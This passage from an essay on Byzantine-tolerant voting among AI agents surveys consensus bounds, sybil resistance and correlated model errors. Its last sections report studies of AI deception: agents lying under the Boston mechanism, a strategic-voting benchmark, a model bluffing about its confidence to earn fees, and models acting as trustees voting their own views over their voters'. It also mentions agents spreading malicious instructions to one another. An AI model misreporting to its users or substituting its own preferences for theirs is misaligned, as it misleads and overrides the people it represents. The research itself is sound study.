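If n is too small for Pareto-validity, the honest agents' total disagreement with the Kemeny ranking is still at most n/(n − 2t) times the minimum, because this bound requires only that the agents share a common list. For the four cyclic ballots, that factor is 2. Suppose the agents choose ABCD, one of the Kemeny rankings of the list, and ABCD was the false ballot. A is then ranked first and D last, although all three honest agents prefer D to A. Their total disagreement with ABCD is 10, compared with a minimum of 6 for CDAB, so the ratio is about 1.67.

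Melnyk and colleagues instead had each agent compute a Kemeny ranking from the ballots it received, then used their algorithm to settle on one of these rankings. The second stage has the faults described above. Applying the Kemeny rule once to a common list avoids those faults.

Civit, Gilbert and colleagues (2023), in *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive*, prove that agreeing on the list first never makes a validity condition harder to achieve. Their containment condition requires every possible list to have a decision that would be valid no matter which agents, up to t of them, were Byzantine. A validity condition must meet this requirement to be achievable, because Byzantine agents may follow the procedure and lie only about their preferences, as in the counterexample. With signatures, meeting it is also sufficient, since the agents can agree on a list and then look up a decision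 that is valid in all those cases. Without signatures, n must also exceed 3t.

A trusted counter would have to make the same kind of decision, because it can't tell which ballots are false either. So if n exceeds 3t or the agents can sign their messages, they can guarantee any validity condition of this type that a trusted counter could.

### Other validity conditions

The usual condition in distributed computing is that if all honest agents submit the same value, the group decides on it. This works well for yes-or-no questions but is weak when there are many possible values. *Validity in Network-Agnostic Byzantine Agreement* (Constantinescu, Dufay and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sensors measuring a room's temperature. Honest sensors rarely report exactly the same figure, and as soon as two of them differ, the condition allows any result, including a figure that only a Byzantine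 sensor reported. The condition would not protect the nineteen households either.

Requiring the result to be something that an honest agent submitted is much more demanding. According to Xu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Fault-Tolerant Consensus with Voting Validity*, this is impossible unless n exceeds t times the number of possible inputs. Three options have six possible rankings, so n must exceed 6t. Four options have 24. Here is the largest number of Byzantine agents that a group of nineteen can tolerate under each guarantee, if the agents do not sign their messages:

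| Options | Kemeny bound | Pareto-validity | Result is an honest agent's ballot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Signatures would raise the figures for the Kemeny bound to nine but leave the others unchanged. A group that wants Pareto-validity could instead shorten its list of options, but whoever did so would gain much influence over the result.

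Another option is to let the group make no choice. Constantinescu and colleagues describe a condition called intrusion tolerance, under which the group either chooses an honest agent's input or reports that it has not chosen. This keeps a false ballot from winning, but the building could go without repairs if the group never makes a choice.

**Plurality.** Xu and colleagues want the winner to be the option with the most votes among honest agents. Their example has ten agents, three of them Byzantine. Three honest agents vote for option 0, two for option 1, and one each for options 2 and 3. If the Byzantine agents all vote for option 1, it leads option 0 by five votes to three.

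There is a proof that when up to t agents may be Byzantine, no algorithm can guarantee the right winner if that winner leads by t votes or fewer among the honest agents. A larger lead is enough if all the agents have the same list of votes, since t false votes can't overturn it. In the building, the lift's lead of seven votes to six would be too small if even one agent might be Byzantine.

The agents usually can't see how large the honest lead is, but one safe rule is to decide only when an option leads on the common list by more than t votes. Such an option must also lead among honest agents, because Byzantine agents can have contributed at most t to the difference. In the example with ten agents, option 1 leads by only two votes with t = 3, so the group would not decide. Xu and colleagues likewise propose a protocol that gives up the guarantee of reaching a decision to ensure that any decision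 it reaches is right.

A group that must decide can accept a near-winner instead. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work on a condition that allows an option to win if no other option beats it by more than δ votes among honest agents. This is impossible if δ is smaller than t, but choosing the option with the most votes on a common list meets the condition for δ = t.

When the inputs are numbers, Stolz and Wattenhofer proposed in 2015 that the result should lie near the median of the honest agents' inputs. Melnyk and colleagues report that agents can agree on a value at most t/2 positions away from that median.

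The seven proposals for the repair fund, which are $10, $12, $14, $16, $18 and two of $1,000, show where the t/2 comes from. Any two may be false. If the two highest are false, the honest median is $14. If the two lowest are false, it is $18. The middle value, $16, is one position from each of these medians, and every other proposal is further from at least one of them.

This works only if the order of the values means something. If the lift were numbered 1, the insulation 2 and the pipes 3, and half the households wanted the lift and half wanted the pipes, the insulation would lie between them only because of the numbering.

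For decisions about several numbers at once, researchers often treat each input as a point and require the result to lie in the **convex hull** of the honest inputs, which is the smallest region that contains those points and every straight line between any two points in the region. With two numbers, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points.

Suppose one third of the agents are at each corner of a triangle, and any one of these groups may be Byzantine. If the group at one corner is Byzantine, the result must lie on the side between the other two. The agents can't tell which group is Byzantine, so the result would have to lie on all three sides, and no point does. With three numbers per agent, four groups at the corners of a triangular pyramid create the same problem, and with d numbers, d + 1 groups do. The number of agents, n, must therefore exceed (d + 1)t, where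 t is the number that may be Byzantine.

That number is also sufficient in a synchronous network if the agents have a common list. Each possible set of honest agents leaves out at most t agents, so any d + 1 of these sets have an agent in common if n exceeds (d + 1)t. The convex hulls of those d + 1 sets then share that agent's point. By Helly's theorem, if every d + 1 of the hulls share a point, all of them do, so the agents can choose a point that lies in every hull.

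The requirement for ranking m options is the same as for m − 1 numbers, so it grows with the number of options. Earlier methods for several dimensions either tolerated fewer Byzantine agents as the number of dimensions rose or gave trivial results, and Melnyk and colleagues presented their own as the first to avoid both problems. The counterexample shows that this claim is false for Pareto-validity, though it remains true for the Kemeny bound, which holds for any number of options.

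### Late messages

If messages can take arbitrarily long, an agent can't tell a slow honest agent from a silent Byzantine one. The group has to decide once it has n − t ballots, and up to t of those may still be false. For Pareto-validity, the argument about cycles now applies to n − t ballots instead of n, so n must exceed (m + 1)t. Nineteen agents with three options could then tolerate four Byzantine agents instead of six. Convex-hull validity also tolerates fewer Byzantine agents. For ballots of two numbers, Constantinescu and colleagues give a limit of just under a quarter of the agents, compared with a third when messages arrive on time.

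Agents also need randomness to reach agreement over a network with no limit on message delays. In the 1980s, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee agreement on such a network if even one agent may stop working. Randomized procedures avoid this problem because the chance that they are still running shrinks towards zero over time.

Agents may not know whether their network will deliver messages on time. Constantinescu and colleagues study procedures that must tolerate a certain number of Byzantine agents if messages arrive on time, and a possibly smaller number if they don't. With signatures, n must exceed the second number plus twice the first. Nineteen agents could tolerate eight Byzantine agents if messages arrive on time and two if they don't. The result covers every validity condition that the agents can't satisfy by always choosing the same default.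 Each condition must also pass a test like the containment condition, but one that allows for missing honest ballots. *On the Validity of Consensus* (2023) established this kind of test for networks that deliver messages on time only after some unknown point.

Letting honest agents finish with slightly different rankings doesn't necessarily help either. Wood, Mendes and Pulaj (2024) prove impossibility results in *Distributed Agreement in the Arrovian Framework* for agents whose final rankings need only be within a small Kendall tau distance of each other.

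### Rounds and messages

The oldest way to build a common list is for agents to repeat everything they have heard, including who told them what. Lamport and colleagues' version needs only t + 1 rounds, but the number of reports grows rapidly. With nineteen agents and t = 6, each ballot generates about 175 million reports, and all nineteen generate about 3.3 billion. Melnyk and colleagues designed their algorithm partly to avoid this growth. Its total traffic is proportional to t × n² × m log m bits, where m log m is roughly the length of a ranking.

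But agents can agree on a common list with less communication. Each agent can send its ballot to all the others, who then run an ordinary agreement procedure on what they received. If the sender is honest, all honest agents start with the same ballot and keep it. If the sender is Byzantine, the honest agents still end up with a single version of its ballot. The number of messages needed to run this for all n ballots in parallel is roughly proportional to t × n³, or about 41,000 for the building before constant factors.

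Longer ballots add surprisingly little. Civit and colleagues cite methods for building a common list whose traffic is proportional to

n²ℓ + n³κ

bits, where ℓ is the length of a ballot and κ is a security parameter that sets the length of signatures and similar data. The first term is the cost of delivering n ballots to n agents, which is hard to avoid. If each of the nineteen agents submitted 1,000 characters of text and κ were 256, the total would be about 0.6 megabytes, again before constant factors.

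Civit and colleagues prove that every deterministic procedure for a non-trivial agreement problem needs at least t²/32 messages in the worst case, even if faulty agents only lose messages and never lie. That is barely more than one message for the building, but 3,200 for a group with 320 faulty agents. *Improving Round and Communication Metrics in Consensus* (Tsimos, 2025) presents a deterministic procedure whose traffic grows with n times the actual number of faults, so it can send less when few agents misbehave. *Partial Synchrony for Free* (2024) describes one that needs on the order of n² bits, uses no cryptography, and still works if messages are late for an unknown period at the start.

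Time may matter more than traffic for a small group. Every deterministic procedure that tolerates t Byzantine agents needs at least t + 1 rounds in the worst case, so the building needs seven rounds if six agents may be Byzantine. Randomness can reduce the number of rounds in large groups. Against an adversary that chooses which agents to corrupt while the procedure is running, the known minimum is proportional to t/√(n log n) rounds, and *Improved Byzantine Agreement under an Adaptive Adversary* (2025) presents a method that nearly achieves this when t is near √n.

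## Can faulty agents be counted when agents are copies of one another?

With unsigned messages, the nineteen agents in the building can tolerate up to six Byzantine members. This guarantee assumes that the agents represent nineteen different households and that no more than six are faulty. On an open platform, the agents may not represent nineteen households, because anyone who can run one AI agent can run fifty. The limit of six faulty agents is also hard to defend if they all use the same model, since whatever misleads one may mislead the rest.

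### Voting under several names

A voting rule is false-name-proof if no agent can gain by casting extra votes under other names. Majority rule between two options is strategyproof but not false-name-proof.

The requirement that agents gain nothing by voting under false names leaves votes very little power. Suppose a rule meets it and chooses between A and B, perhaps by lottery. Suppose the rule also treats all voters alike and both options alike, and never makes an agent worse off for voting. Once A has one vote, another vote can't raise A's chance of winning, because then A's supporter would gain by casting it under a false name. It can't lower that chance either, because then a real second supporter would do better by not voting. The same is true of B. So 100 votes against 1 must give the same chances as 1 against 1, which is a coin toss because the rule treats both options alike. In *Optimal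 False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008), the best available rule when extra votes are free is to pick the unanimous choice if there is one and toss a coin otherwise.

In 2008, Vincent Conitzer found all the rules of this kind for more than two options, and *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) describes them. With some fixed probability, such a rule picks an option at random. Otherwise it draws two options at random and picks the one that everybody prefers, or tosses a coin if the voters disagree. The nineteen households aren't unanimous on any pair of plans, so each plan would win with probability one third, whatever the margins. Even if eighteen households submitted BCA, a single ACB ballot would give each plan the same one-third chance.

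Bonifacio and Fioravanti also consider a weaker requirement, which guards only against agents that repeat their own ballot. Duplicate ballots then can't change the result, so without lotteries the result can depend only on which rankings appear, not on how many agents submit each. If ABC, BCA and CAB all appear, nothing distinguishes the three options, so a rule that treats them alike can't select one.

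Casting extra votes may cost something, such as the effort of opening another account. For two options that each have at least one vote, Wagman and Conitzer's best rule is

A's chance of winning = 1/2 + c × (votes for A − votes for B)

up to a maximum of 1 and a minimum of 0. Here c is the cost of an extra vote as a share of what winning is worth to the agent. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most c, so it never pays for itself. If c is 0.15, pipes would beat insulation by 10 votes to 9 with a 65 percent chance, and a lead of four votes would be safe. In large groups the majority's choice almost always wins, because margins tend to grow with the square root of the group's size or faster.

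Coalitions can defeat this rule by sharing the cost of extra votes. With two agents on each side, the two that prefer A could each pay 0.15 to cast one extra vote, raising A's chance of winning from 50 to 80 percent. A rule that prevents this must respond much more weakly to votes. With c at 0.1, a two-to-one majority in a large group would win only about 57 percent of the time. The cost may also be close to zero for agents that can open accounts themselves, and a hostile agent may be willing to pay it.

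### Favouring the status quo

Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, assume that some fake or duplicate voters, known as sybils, will always get in. They limit the damage by making it harder to change the status quo. If σ is the share of sybils among all voters, a proposal needs more than

1/2 + σ/2

of the votes. Even if every sybil supports the proposal, this ensures that a majority of genuine voters support it too.

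Suppose the building is voting on whether to buy new pipes or leave the fund unspent, and three of the 19 agents are sybils. The pipes need at least 12 votes. If all three sybils vote for the pipes, nine genuine agents must also vote for them, which is still a majority of the 16 genuine agents. But if the sybils vote against the pipes, 12 of the 16 genuine agents must vote for them.

| Sybils among 19 agents | Votes needed for change | Genuine agents | Share of them needed if sybils oppose |
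|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 19 | 53% |
| 3 | 12 | 16 | 75% |
| 6 | 13 | 13 | 100% |
| 7 | 14 | 12 | Impossible |

Once sybils make up a third of the voters, they can block any change, although they still can't force one.

Adding one imaginary vote for the status quo per suspected sybil gives the same threshold. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) extends this idea to other kinds of decision. In the earlier repair fund example, two hostile proposals of $1,000 moved the median contribution from $14 to $16. If the current contribution is $12, adding two imaginary proposals of $12 brings the median back to $14.

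Abstention makes the problem worse. In one of Meir and colleagues' examples, three genuine voters want to keep the status quo, but only one of them votes, so two sybils win 2 to 1. Adding two imaginary votes for the status quo reverses the result. The more genuine voters might abstain, the more imaginary votes the group needs, and the harder it becomes to change the status quo.

The group also has to estimate σ. Shahaf and colleagues suggest checking a random sample of voters, for instance by looking at their Facebook profiles. A language model could easily write such a profile, so a check on AI agents would probably have to trace each one to its principal. Keeping the status quo also isn't always safe. If the old pipes are about to burst, a saboteur needs only enough votes to block their replacement.

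### Copies that err together

Verifying agents' identities doesn't make their errors independent. Suppose nine agents answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 20 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 2 percent of the time. If the agents are copies that always give the same answer, the majority is wrong 20 percent of the time, as often as a single agent.

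Agents in real groups probably share some of their errors but not all. Suppose each of nine agents is wrong on 20 percent of questions. The same 5 percent of questions mislead all nine, and the agents err independently on the rest. The majority is then wrong about 5.7 percent of the time. Increasing the group to 99 agents would remove nearly all the majority's errors on the other questions, but it would still be wrong on the 5 percent that mislead every agent.

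Byzantine fault tolerance allows faulty agents to collude as much as they like, provided there are no more than t of them. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having language models certify decisions, is therefore slightly inaccurate in describing it as assuming that agents fail independently. But independence is often what makes a particular value of t believable. Among 99 agents that are each wrong 20 percent of the time, more than 32 will be wrong at once about 0.1 percent of the time if their errors are independent. If the agents are identical, all 99 will be wrong together 20 percent of the time.

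### The honest quorum problem

*The Honest Quorum Problem* (He and Yu, 2026) studies AI validators that vote on changes to computer systems. In its example, a request would give an account permission to modify a live system that it should only be able to read. Each validator receives the same evidence, votes once, signs its vote and responds on time. Enough of them approve the request for the system to make the change, even though it violates the system's own security rules. The paper calls such validators "honest" because they follow the protocol, even though their judgement is wrong.

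Agreement among validators provably doesn't guarantee a valid decision. In the proof, no validator is Byzantine, but enough of them mistakenly approve the same invalid request for it to pass. Every signature is genuine, no validator has voted twice, and all the machines record the same decision, so the protocol has worked as designed. Counting the votes differently wouldn't help, because the validators could have cast the same votes on a valid request. The group needs other evidence of validity, or a reason to believe that only a limited number of validators will make the same mistake.

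Adding copies of a model doesn't provide such a reason. If a flaw sometimes makes every copy approve an invalid request, and the copies have enough votes to approve it on their own, the risk of a wrong approval is at least as high as the chance that the flaw has this effect.

He and Yu therefore add two quantities to the usual t. Let e be the largest number of non-Byzantine validators that will approve the same invalid request, and u the largest number whose approval will be missing when a request is valid. Both are limits that hold with a chosen probability. The number of approvals required, q, must meet three conditions:

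- q > t + e, so that an invalid request can't pass.
- q > (n + t)/2, so that two conflicting requests can't both pass.
- q ≤ n − t − u, so that a valid request can pass.

The second condition doesn't include e, because a mistaken validator still votes only once.

He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven validators, one of them Byzantine. If the seven are clones, with e = 5 and u = 2, the group must require seven approvals but can count on only four for a valid request. If they come from three model families, with e = 2 and u = 1, requiring five approvals works. Treating mistaken validators as Byzantine would be simpler but require ten validators instead of seven.

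Using different models helps only if it lowers e. He and Yu cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written versions of a program failed together. Measuring the correlation between pairs of agents also doesn't show how often more than two err together. Suppose two agents each err half the time, independently of each other. If a third errs exactly when just one of them does, all three never err together. If it errs exactly when both or neither do, all three err together a quarter of the time. Every pair of agents is uncorrelated in both cases.

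Estimating e requires many test cases with known answers. He and Yu note that a few hundred can't show that failures happen only once in a million decisions. An attacker can also search for cases that expose a weakness the validators share, which makes the average failure rate misleading. He and Yu recommend repeating the tests about every 30 days, and immediately if any model changes.

### Are classical protocols unsuitable for language models?

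Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, goes further and calls classical Byzantine guarantees "inapplicable" to networks of such agents. According to the survey, Jo and Park proved that agents with random outputs need verification methods that no classical protocol provides.

The cited paper, *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025), contains no such proof. It describes and tests a system in which some agents answer questions and others score the answers. The system relies on two classical tools, a Byzantine broadcast protocol and the geometric median. These tools remain useful when outputs are random, because a broadcast protocol only has to deliver the same message to everyone, however the sender produced it. He and Yu's proof shows that the protocol can't make the message correct.

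Chu's objection that the number of compromised agents may change over time is stronger. Suppose one agent in the building starts out hostile, and each hostile agent can turn one other agent hostile every round by sending it malicious instructions. After three rounds there are eight hostile agents, which exceeds the limit of six, and a deterministic procedure may need seven rounds to finish. Some classical models let an attacker choose its victims while the procedure is running, but they still cap the total at t.

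### Using patterns of agreement

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, propose two ways to combine language models' answers to multiple-choice questions. The first, Optimal Weight, gives each model's vote a weight of

ln((K − 1) × x/(1 − x))

where x is the model's accuracy and K is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, a model that is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, and one that is right 60 percent of the time gets about 0.4. The better model can therefore outvote five of the others. If the models' errors are independent, no other method is more accurate on average.

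Without an answer key, nobody knows how accurate each model is, so Ai and colleagues estimate accuracy from how often the models agree. Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, while models that guess agree only by chance.

The second method, Inverse Surprising Popularity, uses these patterns of agreement directly. It is based on an earlier method that looks for answers more popular than people expect. Ai and colleagues estimate the models' predictions of each other's answers from past answers, instead of asking the models for them. For each model, the method calculates how likely that model would have been to choose a given answer if the other models had answered differently. Adding these probabilities gives the answer's expected number of votes, and the answer whose actual votes exceed that number by the most wins.

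Suppose two of four models are always right and the other two guess. If the reliable pair choose A and the other two choose B, a majority vote is tied. The method uses the reliable pair's record of always agreeing to calculate expected votes of about 1.7 for A and 2.3 for B. A wins because it received two votes, which is more than expected.

On three datasets, Optimal Weight with estimated accuracies was 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points more accurate than majority voting at combining the answers of four strong models. Shared errors remained a serious problem. On general-knowledge questions where at least two models chose the same wrong answer, majority voting was right 17 percent of the time, Inverse Surprising Popularity 19 percent and Optimal Weight 25 percent.

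Copies can mislead these methods because they always agree with one another. Suppose two of the four models are identical copies that are right 60 percent of the time, and the other two are independent and right 80 percent of the time. If the copies choose A and the others choose B, B has a 91 percent chance of being right. Inverse Surprising Popularity would still choose A, because it treats the copies' perfect agreement as a sign of accuracy. The main theorems exclude such cases by assuming that models err independently. Ai and colleagues tested groups of eight models, two from each of four families, and still got slightly better results than majority voting. But models in the same family differed in size or version, so none were exact copies.

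Neither method carries over to preferences, because both assume that one of the options is correct. One of the three datasets consists of preferences between pairs of responses, but even there the methods treat the preferred response as the right answer. Like the earlier filter for suspicious voters, they could penalise a household for having unusual tastes. Agents may also agree because their households want the same thing, in which case every ballot should count in full.

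Shared errors can still distort a vote on preferences. Suppose the agents of all six CBA households use the same model and all make the earlier mistake about the week without water. They then rank the pipes last and submit BAC. Insulation would have lost to the pipes by 9 votes to 10 but now beats them by 15 to 4, and the count shows no sign of a fault.

The counter could look for such errors before the vote by giving the agents descriptions of invented households whose rankings it has already decided. Each test ballot then has a right answer, so the counter can measure how many agents make the same mistake. The results would be useful only if the invented households expressed themselves much as the real ones do.

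## Do AI agents misreport when it pays?

The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that almost every voting rule rewards some false ballots. To take advantage of this, an AI agent must be willing to lie and able to tell which lies would work. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from matching markets, where applicants rank places such as jobs or schools and a fixed procedure, called a mechanism, decides who goes where.

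In matching, unlike voting, each applicant gets its own place and cares only about that. The theorem therefore doesn't apply, and several reasonable mechanisms are strategyproof for applicants. This lets experimenters compare how agents behave when lying can benefit them and when it can't.

### Five ways to assign places

Suppose three parents want places at three nurseries, X, Y and Z, each with room for one child. Parents 1 and 2 rank them XYZ, and parent 3 ranks them YXZ. X gives priority to parent 1, then 2, then 3. Y gives priority to parent 2, then 3, then 1.

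The **Boston mechanism**, named after the city that used it for its public schools, makes every admission final immediately. If all three parents are honest, X admits parent 1's child and Y admits parent 3's. X rejects parent 2's child, who ends up at Z because Y is already full. Parent 2 would have done better by lying and ranking Y first, because Y would then have admitted parent 2's child instead of parent 3's.

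Deferred acceptance makes admissions provisional. When X rejects parent 2, that parent applies to Y, which drops parent 3 in favour of parent 2. Parent 2 therefore gets Y without lying. No applicant can gain by misreporting under this mechanism.

**Random serial dictatorship** puts applicants in a random order, and each takes the best place left on its list. Lying can't help here either.

Under **top trading cycles**, each applicant points to its favourite place, and each place points to the applicant with the highest priority there. Following the pointers always leads to a closed loop, and everyone in the loop gets the place they pointed to. For example, if one parent has top priority at X but wants Y, and another has top priority at Y but wants X, they swap. The process then repeats with the remaining applicants and places. This mechanism too is strategyproof for applicants.

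Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance corrects a form of waste in ordinary deferred acceptance, where an applicant may hold a place for a while, cause someone else's rejection, and then lose the place anyway. The adjusted version deletes the place from that applicant's list and starts again. This does not harm the applicant and may help others, but it lets some applicants benefit from lying about their preferences.

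### Honesty under each mechanism

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) tested all five mechanisms with five agents applying for five places. The agents ran on a December 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 or a September 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent knew everybody's preferences and priorities, which made profitable lies as easy as possible to find. The experiment combined five sets of preferences with three descriptions of the market and ran 100 trials of each combination, for 1,500 trials per model under each mechanism.

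| Mechanism | Can an applicant gain by lying? | Share of truthful lists |
|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | No | 99–100% |
| Deferred acceptance | No | Close to 100% in most settings |
| Top trading cycles | No | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | Sometimes | Usually lower than under deferred acceptance |
| Boston | Yes | By far the lowest |

The misreports under the Boston mechanism look like deliberate strategy. The same models almost always reported truthfully under deferred acceptance, so they were responding to the rule. Agents that misreported under the Boston mechanism also often got better places than they would have if everyone had been honest, though this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of each agent's own misreport, since other agents were misreporting too.

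Top trading cycles is strategyproof, so self-interest can't explain Gemini's misreports under it. Some may have been harmless, because Hoshino and colleagues count a list as truthful only if it matches the true ranking exactly, and an agent loses nothing by leaving out a place it could never get. Other misreports did damage. When all applicants are honest, top trading cycles always reaches a result in which no applicant could gain without another losing. In some job-market settings, fewer than half of the trials reached such a result. At least some agents had apparently misunderstood the rule or reasoned badly about it.

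Under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, a well-chosen lie could help an agent in two of the five sets of preferences. Some agents did lie in those two sets, but they often got worse places as a result.

A strategyproof rule removes the incentive for the lies seen under the Boston mechanism, but it doesn't help an agent that misunderstands the rule. That agent needs a simpler rule or a better explanation. Agents were almost perfectly honest under random serial dictatorship, the simplest of the five rules to follow.

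### Comparison with people

For the two sets of preferences in which lying could pay under efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance, Hoshino and colleagues compared their agents with people in an earlier experiment:

| Mechanism | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | about 55% truthful | 95% truthful |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | about 70% truthful | 87% truthful |

People were more honest under the mechanism that sometimes rewards lying, while the agents were more honest under the one that never does, which is closer to what theory predicts. In other studies, which used different instructions, 40 to 60 percent of people told the truth under random serial dictatorship.

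The agents may have already known the theory. In their written reasoning, some named the mechanism or said that honesty was the best strategy, although the prompts mentioned neither. Hoshino and colleagues suggest that designers publish explanations of their mechanisms so that models can draw on them. If honesty depends on such knowledge, agents may be less reliable under a newly invented rule.

The description of the market also affected truth-telling, which fell by about four percentage points on average when the experimenters presented the same problem as a job market instead of as high-school admissions or nursery places. The drop was most visible with GPT-5.2. The description doesn't change which lies benefit an agent, so an agent that only calculated its own interest would have ignored it.

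The mechanisms still worked better than leaving the agents to negotiate. In one version of the experiment, agents exchanged messages with randomly assigned partners for up to 30 rounds. At most 60 percent of trials in any setting produced a stable match, in which no applicant and employer would both prefer each other to the partners they got. Deferred acceptance produced a stable match in at least 86 percent of trials in every setting. Negotiation did better when applicants could choose whom to approach, and in a few settings it almost always produced a stable match.

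One reason for caution is that the paper's appendix prints the instructions for the efficiency-adjusted mechanism under the heading for deferred acceptance. This is probably just an error in the appendix, because agents behaved differently under the two mechanisms in nearly every setting. More importantly, GPT-5.2 ran with extended reasoning switched off. A model that reasons for longer might make fewer mistakes under top trading cycles, but it might also find the profitable lies that these agents missed. The study did not test the leading models of December 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

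### A test for strategic voting

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* describes a benchmark of the same behaviour in elections. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) generated 600 elections with five voters and three to five options. A language model plays one voter. It receives its true ranking of the options, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, and must return a ballot.

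In one example, a model is one of three voters in a plurality election, with ties broken alphabetically. The other two voters submit the rankings ABC and BCA, and the model's true ranking is CBA. If the model votes honestly, each option gets one vote and A wins, which is the result it likes least. If it ranks B first, B wins.

The elections are small enough for a program to try every possible ballot (at most 120 rankings, or 32 combinations under approval voting). This determines whether a model can gain by lying and which ballots achieve the best result. Lying can help in exactly half of the elections. The other half test whether a model lies when it has nothing to gain.

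The scores separate a model's willingness to lie from its skill at lying. They measure how often it finds a profitable false ballot, how often it finds the best one, how often it tries and fails, and how often it submits a false ballot when none could help. One weakness is that any departure from the honest ranking counts as false, so under plurality, a model that only reorders the options below its first choice would look as if it had attempted manipulation.

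The benchmark covers plurality, Borda, approval voting, instant-runoff voting and Copeland's rule. It uses four prompts. One tells the model to vote according to its true preferences, and another tells it to get the best winner it can. A third adds that honest voting is important for collective decisions. The last tells the model to act as an expert in voting theory and find the best ballot. None simply tells the model to represent somebody, so the benchmark can't show what an agent would do by default. The prompts also request only the ballot, with a limit of 256 tokens (short pieces of text), which leaves little room for written calculations.

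Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues plan to test four models but report only how simple strategies score. An honest voter never finds a profitable lie. A voter that picks ballots at random finds one in 22 percent of the elections where one exists, with a rate of 30 percent under instant-runoff voting and 13 percent under Borda. A model must beat the overall 22 percent to show any skill.

These figures leave out all the elections in which no lie would work, so they don't show that instant-runoff voting is easier to manipulate. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite a study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit that trained more than 100,000 neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information. Borda was easier for the networks to manipulate than instant-runoff voting. The networks were not language models and learned by training, so the results don't show how an agent would vote under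 a rule described to it in words.

### Overstating confidence to win work

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) study agents that can earn money by exaggerating their ability. Although the exaggeration isn't about preferences, the study is relevant because it shows how much a language model will distort a report when a payment depends on it.

In the model, a user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself at a cost of 0.50, or pay an AI agent 0.10 and risk failure. Doing it herself nets her 0.50, and delegating nets her p − 0.10 on average, where p is the agent's chance of success, so delegating is better when p is above 0.60. The agent has an 85 percent chance of success on easy tasks and a 15 percent chance on hard ones. It knows which kind it faces and reports high or low confidence. An honest agent would report low confidence on hard tasks and lose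 the fee.

The game has two rounds. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest or how capable it is, and she sees the agent's result only if she delegates. A strategic agent must therefore weigh the first round's fee against the risk that a failure will lose it the second round's fee.

Honest reporting can't last in this game. If the user expected honesty, she would blame any failure after a confident report on bad luck. The agent would then bluff, because bluffing would have no downside.

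How often it should bluff depends on its reputation and its patience. Let δ be the weight it gives to the present fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the next. Suppose a single failure would lose the user's trust. Bluffing on a hard task earns the present fee but loses the next one with probability 0.85, so bluffing every time is best if

δ > 0.85 × (1 − δ)

which means δ must be above about 0.46. A more patient agent should bluff on only some hard tasks. If the agent's reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it should always bluff, however patient it is.

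Arghal and colleagues put a language model in the agent's place and told the model its true chance of success, so ignorance of its own ability could not explain a false report. They tested only gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025. Over about 4,000 trials, the model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of hard tasks and 98 percent of easy ones. In the conditions where the theory predicts bluffing on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72 percent of them.

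The model's expectations explain much of the difference. It also had to state what it expected to earn from each report, and it chose the report with the higher stated value 95 percent of the time. But it put the chance that the user would delegate after a confident report at 68 percent on average, when she was certain to. It also overestimated how easily its reputation could be damaged. These errors made the model more honest than its interests required, so an agent that understood the user better might bluff more. Gemini's misunderstanding of top trading cycles, by contrast, made it less honest.

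The effect also appeared when the model judged its own ability on multiple-choice mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points within it. When it reported at least 90 percent confidence, it was right 87 percent of the time outside the game and 74 percent within it.

The prompt described the model as a "strategic" agent that should maximize its payoff and whose reports need not be true. The experiment therefore shows that the model will exaggerate when its instructions encourage it to, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do without such instructions.

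According to Arghal and colleagues, a user who took the agent's exaggerated reports at face value would lose 68 percent of what she could have gained from delegating to an honest agent. About 71 percent of that loss would remain even if she knew exactly how often the agent bluffed, because she could no longer tell from a confident report which tasks are easy. False ballots can cause the same problem. If households with different preferences all have reason to submit the same ballot, whoever counts the votes can't tell those households apart, even knowing this.

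### Misreports without a motive

An agent can also misreport because of how it understands its role. Political theorists distinguish delegates, who vote as their constituents would, from trustees, who vote for what they judge to be in their constituents' interest. *From Delegates to Trustees* (Fulay, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested language models in both roles for invented American voters. Models acting as delegates predicted how the voter would vote on a policy, while those acting as trustees voted based on their estimates of how good each result would be for the voter in the short and long term.

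When most of the weight was on the long term, the trustees' votes moved toward the model's own opinions. On contested policies, GPT-4o (May 2024) cast votes that matched its default position 63 percent of the time as a delegate and 83 percent as a trustee. The match rose from 62 to 73 percent for GPT-4o mini (July 2024), from 57 to 72 percent for a version of Claude Sonnet, and from 65 to 78 percent for a version of Claude Haiku, both from 2025 or earlier.

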